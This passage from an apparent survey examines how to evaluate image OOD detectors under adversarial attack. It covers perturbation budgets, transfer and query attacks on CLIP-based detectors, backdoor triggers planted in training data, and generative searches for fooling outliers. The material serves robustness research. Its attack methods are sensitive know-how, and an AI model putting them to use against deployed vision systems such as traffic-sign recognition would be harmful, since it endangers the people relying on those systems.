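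The requirement that an attacked outlier remain an outlier sets only an upper limit on the budget, and that limit differs from image to image. A few small changes may make a photograph of a red, eight-sided mailbox look like a stop sign, but they would not do the same to a photograph of a lawn. A single budget for the whole dataset is therefore a compromise. Suppose people see a known class in 1% of the attacked outliers at 4/255 and in 6% at 8/255. A tester who uses 8/255 should then say that up to 6 percentage points of the acceptance rate may not be errors. These percentages would have to be measured using attacks on the detector under test, since attacks on robust networks tend to produce more recognisable class features.

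Another approach is to measure the distance between normal images and outliers and choose a budget below half that distance, so that the 2ε condition for a perfect detector holds.

In HALO's toy model, the outliers are 4 units from the nearest normal class, and the two normal classes are 3 units apart. A perfect detector can exist for any budget below 2, but a perfect classifier can exist only for budgets below 1.5. Even with complete knowledge of the data, the largest sensible budget depends on whether the tester is evaluating the classifier or the detector.

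A tester working with real images has only samples, and the smallest distance between a normal input and an outlier is never less in a sample than in the whole population. Suppose normal inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and outliers from 1.2 to 2.2, so the true gap is 0.2. With nine random inputs of each kind, the largest normal input will be about 0.9 and the smallest outlier about 1.3. The measured gap is then 0.4, which seems to allow a budget of 0.15. But a budget of 0.1 is already enough to move both a normal input at 1 and an outlier at 1.2 to 1.1.

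More data corrects the error quickly in one dimension, but very slowly for images, which vary in many independent ways. If the data vary in k independent directions, the distance from a typical point to its nearest neighbour in a sample of n shrinks roughly as n^(−1/k). With k = 20, halving that distance takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times as many images, far more than test sets of 10,000 images provide.

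The ℓ∞ norm makes close pairs even harder to find, because a large difference in one pixel value puts two images far apart. A measured distance well above 2ε is therefore weak evidence that no normal image and outlier are close. A distance below 2ε shows that the two images in that pair are close, though one may be mislabelled. Chen and colleagues removed copies of CIFAR images from ATOM's auxiliary outliers and still expected some normal images to remain. If the closest "outlier" is a photograph of a known class, the tester should remove it from the outliers and leave the budget unchanged.

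The distance between two datasets also does not guarantee that every smaller perturbation preserves what an image shows. The perturbation ball around a photograph of a mailbox might contain a readable picture of a stop sign, even if no photograph in the dataset resembles that picture.

The attacker's physical access is a better basis for choosing the kind of perturbation than its size. An ℓ∞ budget describes an attacker who can change every pixel value, but each only slightly. This fits someone who edits the camera's feed, but that access would also let him make changes larger than 8/255. He would stay within that limit only to avoid attention.

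An attacker with a sticker can instead change a few pixels by a large amount while leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. A sticker that covers 5 by 5 pixels changes 75 values, possibly from one end of the range to the other. The ℓ∞ norm of this change can be 1 and its ℓ2 norm as much as √75, or about 8.7, which neither budget in the table above would allow.

Chen and colleagues tested ATOM against blur, noise, weather effects and other visible corruption, partly because such changes occur in the physical world. With SVHN as the normal data, ATOM accepted 5.47% of outliers under corruption and 7.02% under an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255. When the attacker applied the corruption first and then the ℓ∞ change, ATOM accepted 96.33%. With a different set of training outliers, the combined attack's figure was 7.30%. A tester could not have predicted either result from the ℓ∞ test alone.

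The last remaining reason for choosing a particular budget is convention. Chen and colleagues chose the ℓ∞ norm for ALOE because it is common in adversarial attack research, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues describe 8/255 as the commonly used budget for CIFAR-10. A shared convention is useful because it lets readers compare a new detector with older ones and with robust classifiers.

However, the convention comes from attacks on classifiers, where the budget is meant to keep the input's correct label valid. An outlier has no such label and only has to stay outside every known class. If the known classes are traffic signs, for example, an image of a mailbox can change a great deal before it looks like one.

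Tests with the same budget can also be harder on some datasets than on others. At 8/255, ATOM accepted more than five times as many outliers when the normal data was CIFAR-100 as when it was SVHN.

### Must normal images and outliers have the same budget?

The two attacks often differ in how much the attacker can change the object. Someone who wants a car to mistake a mailbox for a sign can paint his own mailbox, cover it with patterns or photograph it in strange light, as long as the result is still something the detector should reject. A stop sign belongs to the road authority and drivers see it every day, so an attacker who wants to cause false alarms for long has to keep his changes small enough that nobody repairs the sign. On this reasoning, the budget for outliers, ε_out, should be larger than the budget for normal images, ε_in.

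Unequal budgets also change what a detector can achieve. A normal image and an outlier can now reach a common point if the distance between them is at most ε_in + ε_out, instead of 2ε. In the earlier example with g(x) = x, a normal input at 0 and an outlier at 1, budgets of 0.6 on both sides made a perfect detector impossible. If the attacker can move the outlier by 0.6 but the normal input by only 0.2, their scores can get no closer than 0.4 and 0.2, so a threshold of 0.3 always separates them. Testing with 0.6 on both sides would wrongly suggest that no detector can be perfect against this attacker.

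GOOD and ATOM are at one end of this range, with ε_in equal to zero. That suits a system whose normal inputs an attacker can't alter. It is a poor model of a stop sign, where ε_in is small but not zero because a vandal can alter the sign.

The attacker can also own the normal inputs, as in a content-moderation system whose known classes are kinds of banned picture. He can alter a banned picture heavily, as long as it still serves his purpose, to make the detector reject it as unfamiliar. If the system lets unfamiliar pictures through, ε_in should be the larger budget. The tester therefore can't decide which budget should be larger without first describing the application.

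One argument for equal budgets is that they make results easier to compare. Lyons Keenan and colleagues complain that earlier papers used different datasets and attack strengths, which makes comparison difficult and may introduce bias. Letting every researcher choose two budgets would make this worse, since a method that is weak on normal images could look good if ε_in were small. Unequal budgets also make it harder to compare attacks on normal images with attacks on outliers. Enevoldsen and colleagues' single-step attacks had this problem because their budget was larger for outliers than for normal images.

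Testers don't have to choose a single pair of budgets, ε_in for normal images and ε_out for outliers, because they attack each image separately. If they attack both sets at the same five budgets and store the worst score for every image at each budget, they can calculate the AUROC for all 25 combinations from those ten runs. They can then use the equal pairs to compare results with other papers and the unequal pairs to evaluate a particular application.

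### What should an evaluation report?

A tester should publish a curve over ε for normal images and another for outliers, both starting from zero and both at the threshold τ that the system would really use. The false-alarm rate depends only on ε_in and the acceptance rate only on ε_out, so a reader can combine any point on one curve with any point on the other. Suppose a detector has these error rates:

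| Budget | 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal images rejected | 5% | 8% | 14% | 30% | 60% |
| Outliers accepted | 10% | 25% | 45% | 70% | 90% |

An operator who expects changes of up to 1/255 to signs and 4/255 to mailboxes would plan for 8% false alarms and 70% accepted outliers. The operator could not work out either figure from AUROC alone. In Chen and colleagues' traffic-sign test, the network adversarially trained on normal images had a seemingly usable AUROC of 89.92% at 2/255, but its FPR95 was 92.17%.

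Every point on the curve must come from the same network, and the tester should state the budget used to train it. Developers who want to show what retraining for each budget can achieve should plot those results as a separate curve.

The curves also provide a check on the attack. On a fixed network, neither error rate should fall as ε grows, and both should approach 100% when the budget is large enough to turn any image into any other. Sehwag and colleagues' attack on one detector failed this check because its success rate stayed well below 100% even with an unlimited perturbation budget.

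The attack needs a strong enough search at each budget. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ATOM accepted 20.55% of outliers when the attack used 40 PGD steps and one start, and 26.88% when it used 100 steps and five restarts. HALO's average AUROC under the two-sided attack barely changed after 40 steps, falling from 61.81% to 61.75% at 120 steps.

Finally, testers should explain why each curve ends where it does. For outliers, the curve can reasonably end at the budget where people begin to see known classes in more than a small, stated share of the attacked images. For normal images, it can end where people stop agreeing on the original label, or earlier if the owner of the sign would notice the damage and repair it. A tester without such evidence can still stop at 8/255, but should say that the reason is convention.

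## What may the attacker know, and must it start from a given image?

A perturbation budget limits how much an attacker can change an image, but it doesn't specify what the attacker knows about the detector or which image the attack starts from. In the usual test, the attacker can compute gradients through the detector but must start from a given test image. By contrast, someone who wants a car to mistake a mailbox for a stop sign may never have seen the car's network but can choose any mailbox in town.

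### How much does secrecy protect a detector?

An attacker without the model's parameters has two main options. In a transfer attack, he perturbs images against another model he has, called a surrogate, and hopes that they also fool the target. In a query attack, he submits images to the target and uses its outputs to adjust them.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested HALO against both attacks. For the transfer attack, they perturbed images against ATD and gave them to HALO. For the query attack, they ran 1,000 iterations of an adapted Square Attack, which tries random changes and needs no gradients. Their version keeps a change only if it moves the output's entropy in the direction the attacker wants. The table gives HALO's AUROC in percent, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and maximum softmax probability as the score.

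| Attack | CIFAR-100, ID→OOD | CIFAR-100, OOD→ID | CIFAR-100, both | SVHN, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.71 | 85.71 | 85.71 | 95.03 |
| PGD with HALO's gradients | 65.97 | 67.93 | 45.48 | 57.52 |
| Images transferred from ATD | 78.28 | 78.34 | 69.15 | 83.52 |
| Square Attack | 77.41 | 78.39 | 68.56 | 80.80 |

In the two-sided test against CIFAR-100, the white-box attack lowers the AUROC by 40 points and each of the others by about 17.

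The researchers ran these tests to check whether HALO resisted PGD only because its gradients weren't useful to the attack. If so, images made without those gradients might do more damage than PGD's. They did less damage in every comparison, which is some evidence that PGD was working properly, although all three attacks could have missed the worst perturbations.

The gap of about 24 points does not measure what an operator would gain by keeping HALO's parameters secret, because both black-box attacks could be made stronger. The transfer test used a single surrogate with a different kind of detector. HALO's code is public, so an attacker could train a copy on similar data, and images made against that copy would probably transfer better. The query attack could also run past 1,000 iterations. Both black-box figures are therefore upper limits on HALO's AUROC against an attacker with that kind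 of access.

The choice of surrogate matters too. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data and SVHN as the outliers, images made against ATD lowered HALO's two-sided AUROC from 83.59% to 74.89%. Images made against HALO lowered ATD's AUROC more, from 78.22% to 63.31%.

### Attacking a model that anyone can download

Secrecy offers less protection if the target is built on a public model. Few organisations can train very large image models, so most developers download one. Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models* that a few models account for most downloads on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. An attacker therefore has a good chance of guessing which model the target uses.

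In one threat model, the developer downloads a model, uses it unchanged to turn images into features, and adds only a simple classifier and a detector. The attacker doesn't know the classifier's full list of classes or its training data, and may guess wrong about which model the developer downloaded.

To cause a false alarm, he moves the image's features away from where they started. If h(x) is the feature vector, he solves

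minimise cos(h(x + δ), h(x)) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A detector of this kind accepts an image if its features lie near those of a known class. An image that moves far enough from its own class will usually end up near no class at all, so the attacker doesn't need to know where the classes are.

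Inkawhich and colleagues ran this attack with a budget of 16/255 on CLIP models that identified pets, food or ImageNet classes. They fixed the threshold at the value that accepts 95% of clean images. The table gives the percentage of attacked normal images that the detector rejected. The first two columns use images made against the single CLIP model whose attacks transferred best, and the third uses images made against that model, a second CLIP model and DINOv2, which was trained on images without text. The transfer figures are averages over the other CLIP models in the test.

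| Task | Same model | Transfer from one model | Transfer from three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 98.7 | 89.8 | 96.8 |
| Food | 98.9 | 91.3 | 97.4 |
| ImageNet, 20 classes | 99.3 | 76.8 | 91.5 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 85.3 | 54.5 | 68.1 |

The choice of surrogate made a large difference. With another popular CLIP model as the surrogate, transfer rates ranged from 30.3% to 76.5%. Using several surrogates reduces the risk of a poor choice, and adding DINOv2 helped even though all the targets were CLIP models.

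The attack also worked in the other direction. A pet classifier built on DINOv2 rejected 79.2% of the images made against two CLIP models when it used a linear classifier, and 47.8% when it compared images with their nearest neighbours.

An attacker who knows less can partly compensate with a larger perturbation budget. In one comparison, an attacker with access to the target model often needed about half the budget to do as much damage as a transfer attack at 16/255.

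With white-box access to the best surrogate, the attack reduced the pet classifier's accuracy to 0.2%. Under the action definition, rejecting the altered pictures would therefore usually be correct if the fallback does less harm than a wrong label.

For the OOD→ID attack, Inkawhich and colleagues started from random noise, and the attacker needed to know the name of only one class. CLIP maps pictures and text to the same feature space, so the words "this is a photo of a" followed by the class name give the attacker a target. He maximises

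cos(v(x + δ), w) − 0.25 · cos(v(x + δ), v(x)),

where v gives the features of an image and w is the feature vector of the text. The first term moves the image towards the class. The second moves it away from the original noise, which the researchers found helps the attack transfer.

They made 1,000 such images for each task. The CLIP model used to report the white-box results accepted all of them and gave each the intended label, both for pets and for 20 ImageNet classes. When they transferred the images to the most downloaded CLIP model, its detector accepted 69.4% for pets and 82.6% for ImageNet. The AUROC was still 79.6% for pets and 71.6% for ImageNet, so someone who saw only the AUROC could think the detector was stopping most of the images.

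Fort had already shown that a change of only 1/255 can defeat a CLIP detector, but that attack directly targeted the detector for a particular task. The transfer results are more worrying for an operator who relies on secrecy. On these models, a transfer attack could do most of the damage that a white-box attack did, while on HALO it did less than half. HALO's training against perturbations may explain the difference, but the tests also differed in budget, image size and the measures used.

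An attacker may also interfere before the developer trains the model. *Backdooring Outlier Detection Methods* (Taghavi and Mirzaei, 2024) considers an attacker who can alter 10% of the training images but has no access to the model. He plants triggers, faint patterns that he can later add to an image to control the detector. To make outliers pass, he distorts normal images until they can stand in for outliers, adds a trigger and gives them the label of a known class. To cause false alarms, he adds a different trigger to a normal image and enters copies of it under every class label, so that the network learns to be uncertain on images with that trigger. On street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, the detector had an AUROC of 84.1% on clean images, so a developer who tested only on those would see nothing wrong. The AUROC was 2.3% when both normal images and outliers carried triggers, and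 none of seven defences against such attacks raised it above 15.8%.

### What if the attacker can choose the outlier?

Suppose a tester has five photographs of mailboxes and a detector with τ = 0.5. The last column gives the lowest score an attacker can reach within the budget.

| Photograph | Score, unaltered | Lowest score within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.65 |
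| C | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| E | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The detector accepts one outlier photograph, E, without any alteration, and the attack gets it to accept D as well. A standard test would therefore report that two of the five outliers, or 40%, get through. But an attacker who can choose the photograph would submit E unaltered and succeed every time.

The standard test finds the worst point near each randomly drawn outlier and averages the results. An attacker with a free choice needs only the worst point over all outliers, so he succeeds whenever

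min over x in O and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of g(x + δ) ≤ τ,

where O is the set of all outliers he can obtain. If O contains a single photograph like E, the budget makes no difference.

Most attackers fall somewhere in between. Let p be the share of outliers the detector accepts in the standard test. If an attacker collects n random outliers and can check each of them, the probability that at least one is accepted is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, ATOM accepted 1.69% of unaltered outliers and 20.55% of those under an ℓ∞ attack. At those rates, an attacker can have about an even chance of success without perturbing any images, but needs 41 outliers to do so, compared with three if the images are perturbed.

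This calculation assumes that the outliers are independent and that the attacker can check them, for example with access to the detector or a good surrogate. An attacker who has only one attempt and can't check anything in advance succeeds with probability p. How much the attacker gains from choosing the image therefore depends on what he knows.

The same applies to false alarms. At the usual threshold, the detector already rejects 5% of clean normal images, so a vandal who wants cars to miss a stop sign, and doesn't care which one, could look for one that is badly lit.

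### Building an outlier from nothing

Researchers were constructing outliers from scratch before there was a standard test for OOD detectors. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) produced "fooling images" for classifiers of handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs, using either gradient ascent or evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly alter images and keep the ones that work best. Some of the images meant nothing to people, yet the classifiers assigned them to a class with 99.99% confidence. One that looked like television static was classified as a lion. A detector based on softmax confidence would give such an image an OOD score of 0.0001 and accept it.

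Fooling images show that some input can fool a detector, but not whether the detector would fail on a plausible picture of a house number or a face. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, therefore search among pictures of a chosen kind. They argue that a small ball around each test outlier covers too few of the possible outliers.

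Their method uses a generator G, which turns a short list of numbers z into an image. One version of G rotates, shifts, scales and shears a given outlier, and another changes its colours. The third is StyleGAN2, a generative network that they trained on the outlier dataset, which generates new house numbers or faces from a z with 64 entries. The attacker sees only the OOD score.

The search has to avoid getting stuck at a point that is merely better than its neighbours. Yoon and colleagues define a probability distribution over z,

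p(z) ∝ exp(−g(G(z)) / T),

which gives more weight to images with low OOD scores, and explore it with a random walk. Each step proposes a slightly different z. If the new image has a lower score, the walk moves there. If its score is higher by d, the walk still moves there with probability exp(−d/T). They set T to 1, so the walk accepts an increase of 0.5 about 61% of the time and an increase of 2 about 14% of the time. These occasional bad moves let the search leave a poor region. The method runs 2,000 steps from each starting point and keeps the lowest score it found.

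Besides AUROC, they report how the worst outlier ranks against 10,000 normal test images. A rank of 2,000 means 2,000 normal images have lower OOD scores than that outlier, so a perfect detector would have a rank of 10,000. The table gives results for five detectors, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and SVHN as the outliers. CSI measures distances in features that a network learned without class labels.

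| Detector | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, rotated or shifted etc. | AUROC, generated | Worst rank, unaltered | Worst rank, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD | 94.3% | 56.5% | 51.5% | 2,141 | 1,609 |
| ROWL | 99.7% | 67.5% | 65.9% | 5,213 | 260 |
| Outlier exposure | 99.7% | 75.1% | 62.0% | 5,636 | 1,774 |
| ATOM | 99.6% | 90.8% | 61.6% | 6,203 | 1,522 |
| CSI | 99.8% | 94.0% | 89.3% | 8,208 | 6,866 |

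A threshold that accepts 95% of normal images also accepts any outlier with a rank below 9,500. Among the detectors that Yoon and colleagues tested, CSI has the best rank on unaltered images, at 8,208. All of them therefore accept at least one unaltered outlier at this threshold, just as the detector in the example accepts photograph E. Several do so despite having an AUROC above 99%.

One detector can also be better than another on average but worse in the worst case. On generated house numbers, ROWL has a higher AUROC than GOOD but a much lower worst rank. By this measure, GOOD would be the better choice against an attacker who looks for the single most deceptive image, although the usual threshold would accept that image with either detector.

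GOOD's guarantee covers small ℓ∞ changes, but it gave little protection against rotation and shifting. CSI did well against both, probably because its training used similar transformations. A detector that compares features by Mahalanobis distance was especially vulnerable to colour changes and accepted pink and cyan images with high confidence. An attacker who discovered this weakness could exploit it by painting an object, such as a mailbox, in one of those colours.

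The worst images made against one detector also tended to fool others of similar design, but outlier exposure and CSI detected each other's worst cases. Combining two very different detectors might therefore help, although an attacker who knew about both could search for an image that fools both.

### When freedom makes up for ignorance

Hu and Pang (2025), in *Fooling machine learning models*, also search through a generator's images, but they want the classifier to give the result a particular label. They trained StyleGAN on photographs of faces or on cartoon faces, then looked for a face that a classifier of CIFAR-10 images or traffic signs would assign to a chosen class. The problem is

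minimise over z of CE(f(G(z)), t),

where t is the target class and CE is the cross-entropy. With white-box access, they follow the gradient with respect to z for up to 5,000 iterations. Without it, they use Powell's method, which searches along one direction at a time using only the model's outputs, with a limit of 25,000 queries.

They compared this search with attacks that start from a given face and may change each pixel value by at most 8/255. The table gives the average success rate over all 43 traffic-sign classes, with real or generated human faces and no OOD detector.

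| Attack | Starting point | Access to the classifier | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | given face | parameters | 99.30% |
| Generator search | any generated face | parameters | 100.00% |
| ZOO | given face | class probabilities | 2.09% |
| HSJA | given face | final decision | 25.35% |
| Generator search | any generated face | class probabilities | 91.86% |

Being free to choose the face greatly helps an attacker here who can only submit queries, but adds almost nothing for one who knows the parameters. A test that combines black-box access with a fixed starting image can therefore make a system look much safer than it is, because a real attacker without the parameters may still be able to choose the image.

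The comparison isn't entirely fair, since HSJA received less information from each query than the generator search did. HSJA also did better in one of the CIFAR-10 tests, where it succeeded 97.78% of the time with human faces, compared with 90.00% for the generator search. Each figure is based on about ten images per class.

Hu and Pang then added ODIN as a detector and tested the targeted version of the joint attack, which succeeds only if ODIN accepts the face and the classifier gives it the chosen label. Across the networks and kinds of face they tested, the lowest average success rates with white-box access were about 86% on CIFAR-10 and 69% on traffic signs. With queries alone, they were about 40% and 10%. ODIN made the query attack much harder, especially on traffic signs. Hu and Pang report that neither outlier exposure nor ATOM stopped the attack completely.

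### Which attackers should a test represent?

Gilmer and colleagues propose that research claiming to be about security should, at a minimum, give one convincing example of a situation where its rules for the attacker apply. They accept research on hypothetical threats but think it should lean towards situations motivated by the real world.

Most of the threat models above can meet this standard, though in different settings. White-box access is plausible if the developer uses a public model, or if the attacker can buy the same model of car and extract its software. An attack with 25,000 queries is plausible against an online service that returns probabilities and doesn't limit the number of queries, but less plausible against a passing car, because an attacker on the pavement can't see the car's scores. A backdoor is plausible if the developer collects training images from strangers.

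A fixed starting image is harder to justify. It makes sense in Sehwag and colleagues' example of a logo that has to remain recognisable, or when someone wants to get a particular banned picture past a filter. But people who upload harmless pictures to overload human moderators don't care which pictures they use, and neither does someone who wants a car to brake for a sign that isn't there. The standard test measures how often a randomly chosen image works, but these attackers need only one that does.

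Testing with a given image and a fixed budget is still useful because anyone can repeat the test on the same photographs, while the result of a generative search depends on the generator, the length of the search and chance. In Yoon and colleagues' experiment, ROWL's worst rank on generated house numbers averaged 260 over five runs, with a standard error of 179.

Starting from a given image also keeps it fairly clear whether the input is truly OOD. If the tester slightly changes a photograph of a mailbox, the result is probably still a picture of a mailbox, although larger budgets produce some doubtful cases. In an unrestricted search, the image with the lowest OOD score might be a good picture of a stop sign, which the detector should accept. A generator can also restrict the search, for example by producing only faces when the detector is meant to accept traffic signs. But a generator trained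 on street photographs of mailboxes might produce images with a stop sign in the background, so someone would have to inspect the results.

The average is also more useful for comparing detectors. At the usual threshold, all of Yoon and colleagues' detectors fail the worst-case test on unaltered images. Reporting "fail" for each would hide the difference between a detector that accepts 2% of outliers and one that accepts 50%. That difference matters if the attacker has only a few attempts.

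A tester can use a fixed set of images and still account for an attacker who has some choice of starting image. After attacking every outlier in the set, the tester can report both the lowest score and the average result, then use the formula above to estimate an attacker's chance of success with 10 or 100 outliers. In the example with five mailboxes, 40% get past the detector, so an attacker who draws three photographs at random from a large collection of similar ones would have a 78% chance of getting at least one past it.
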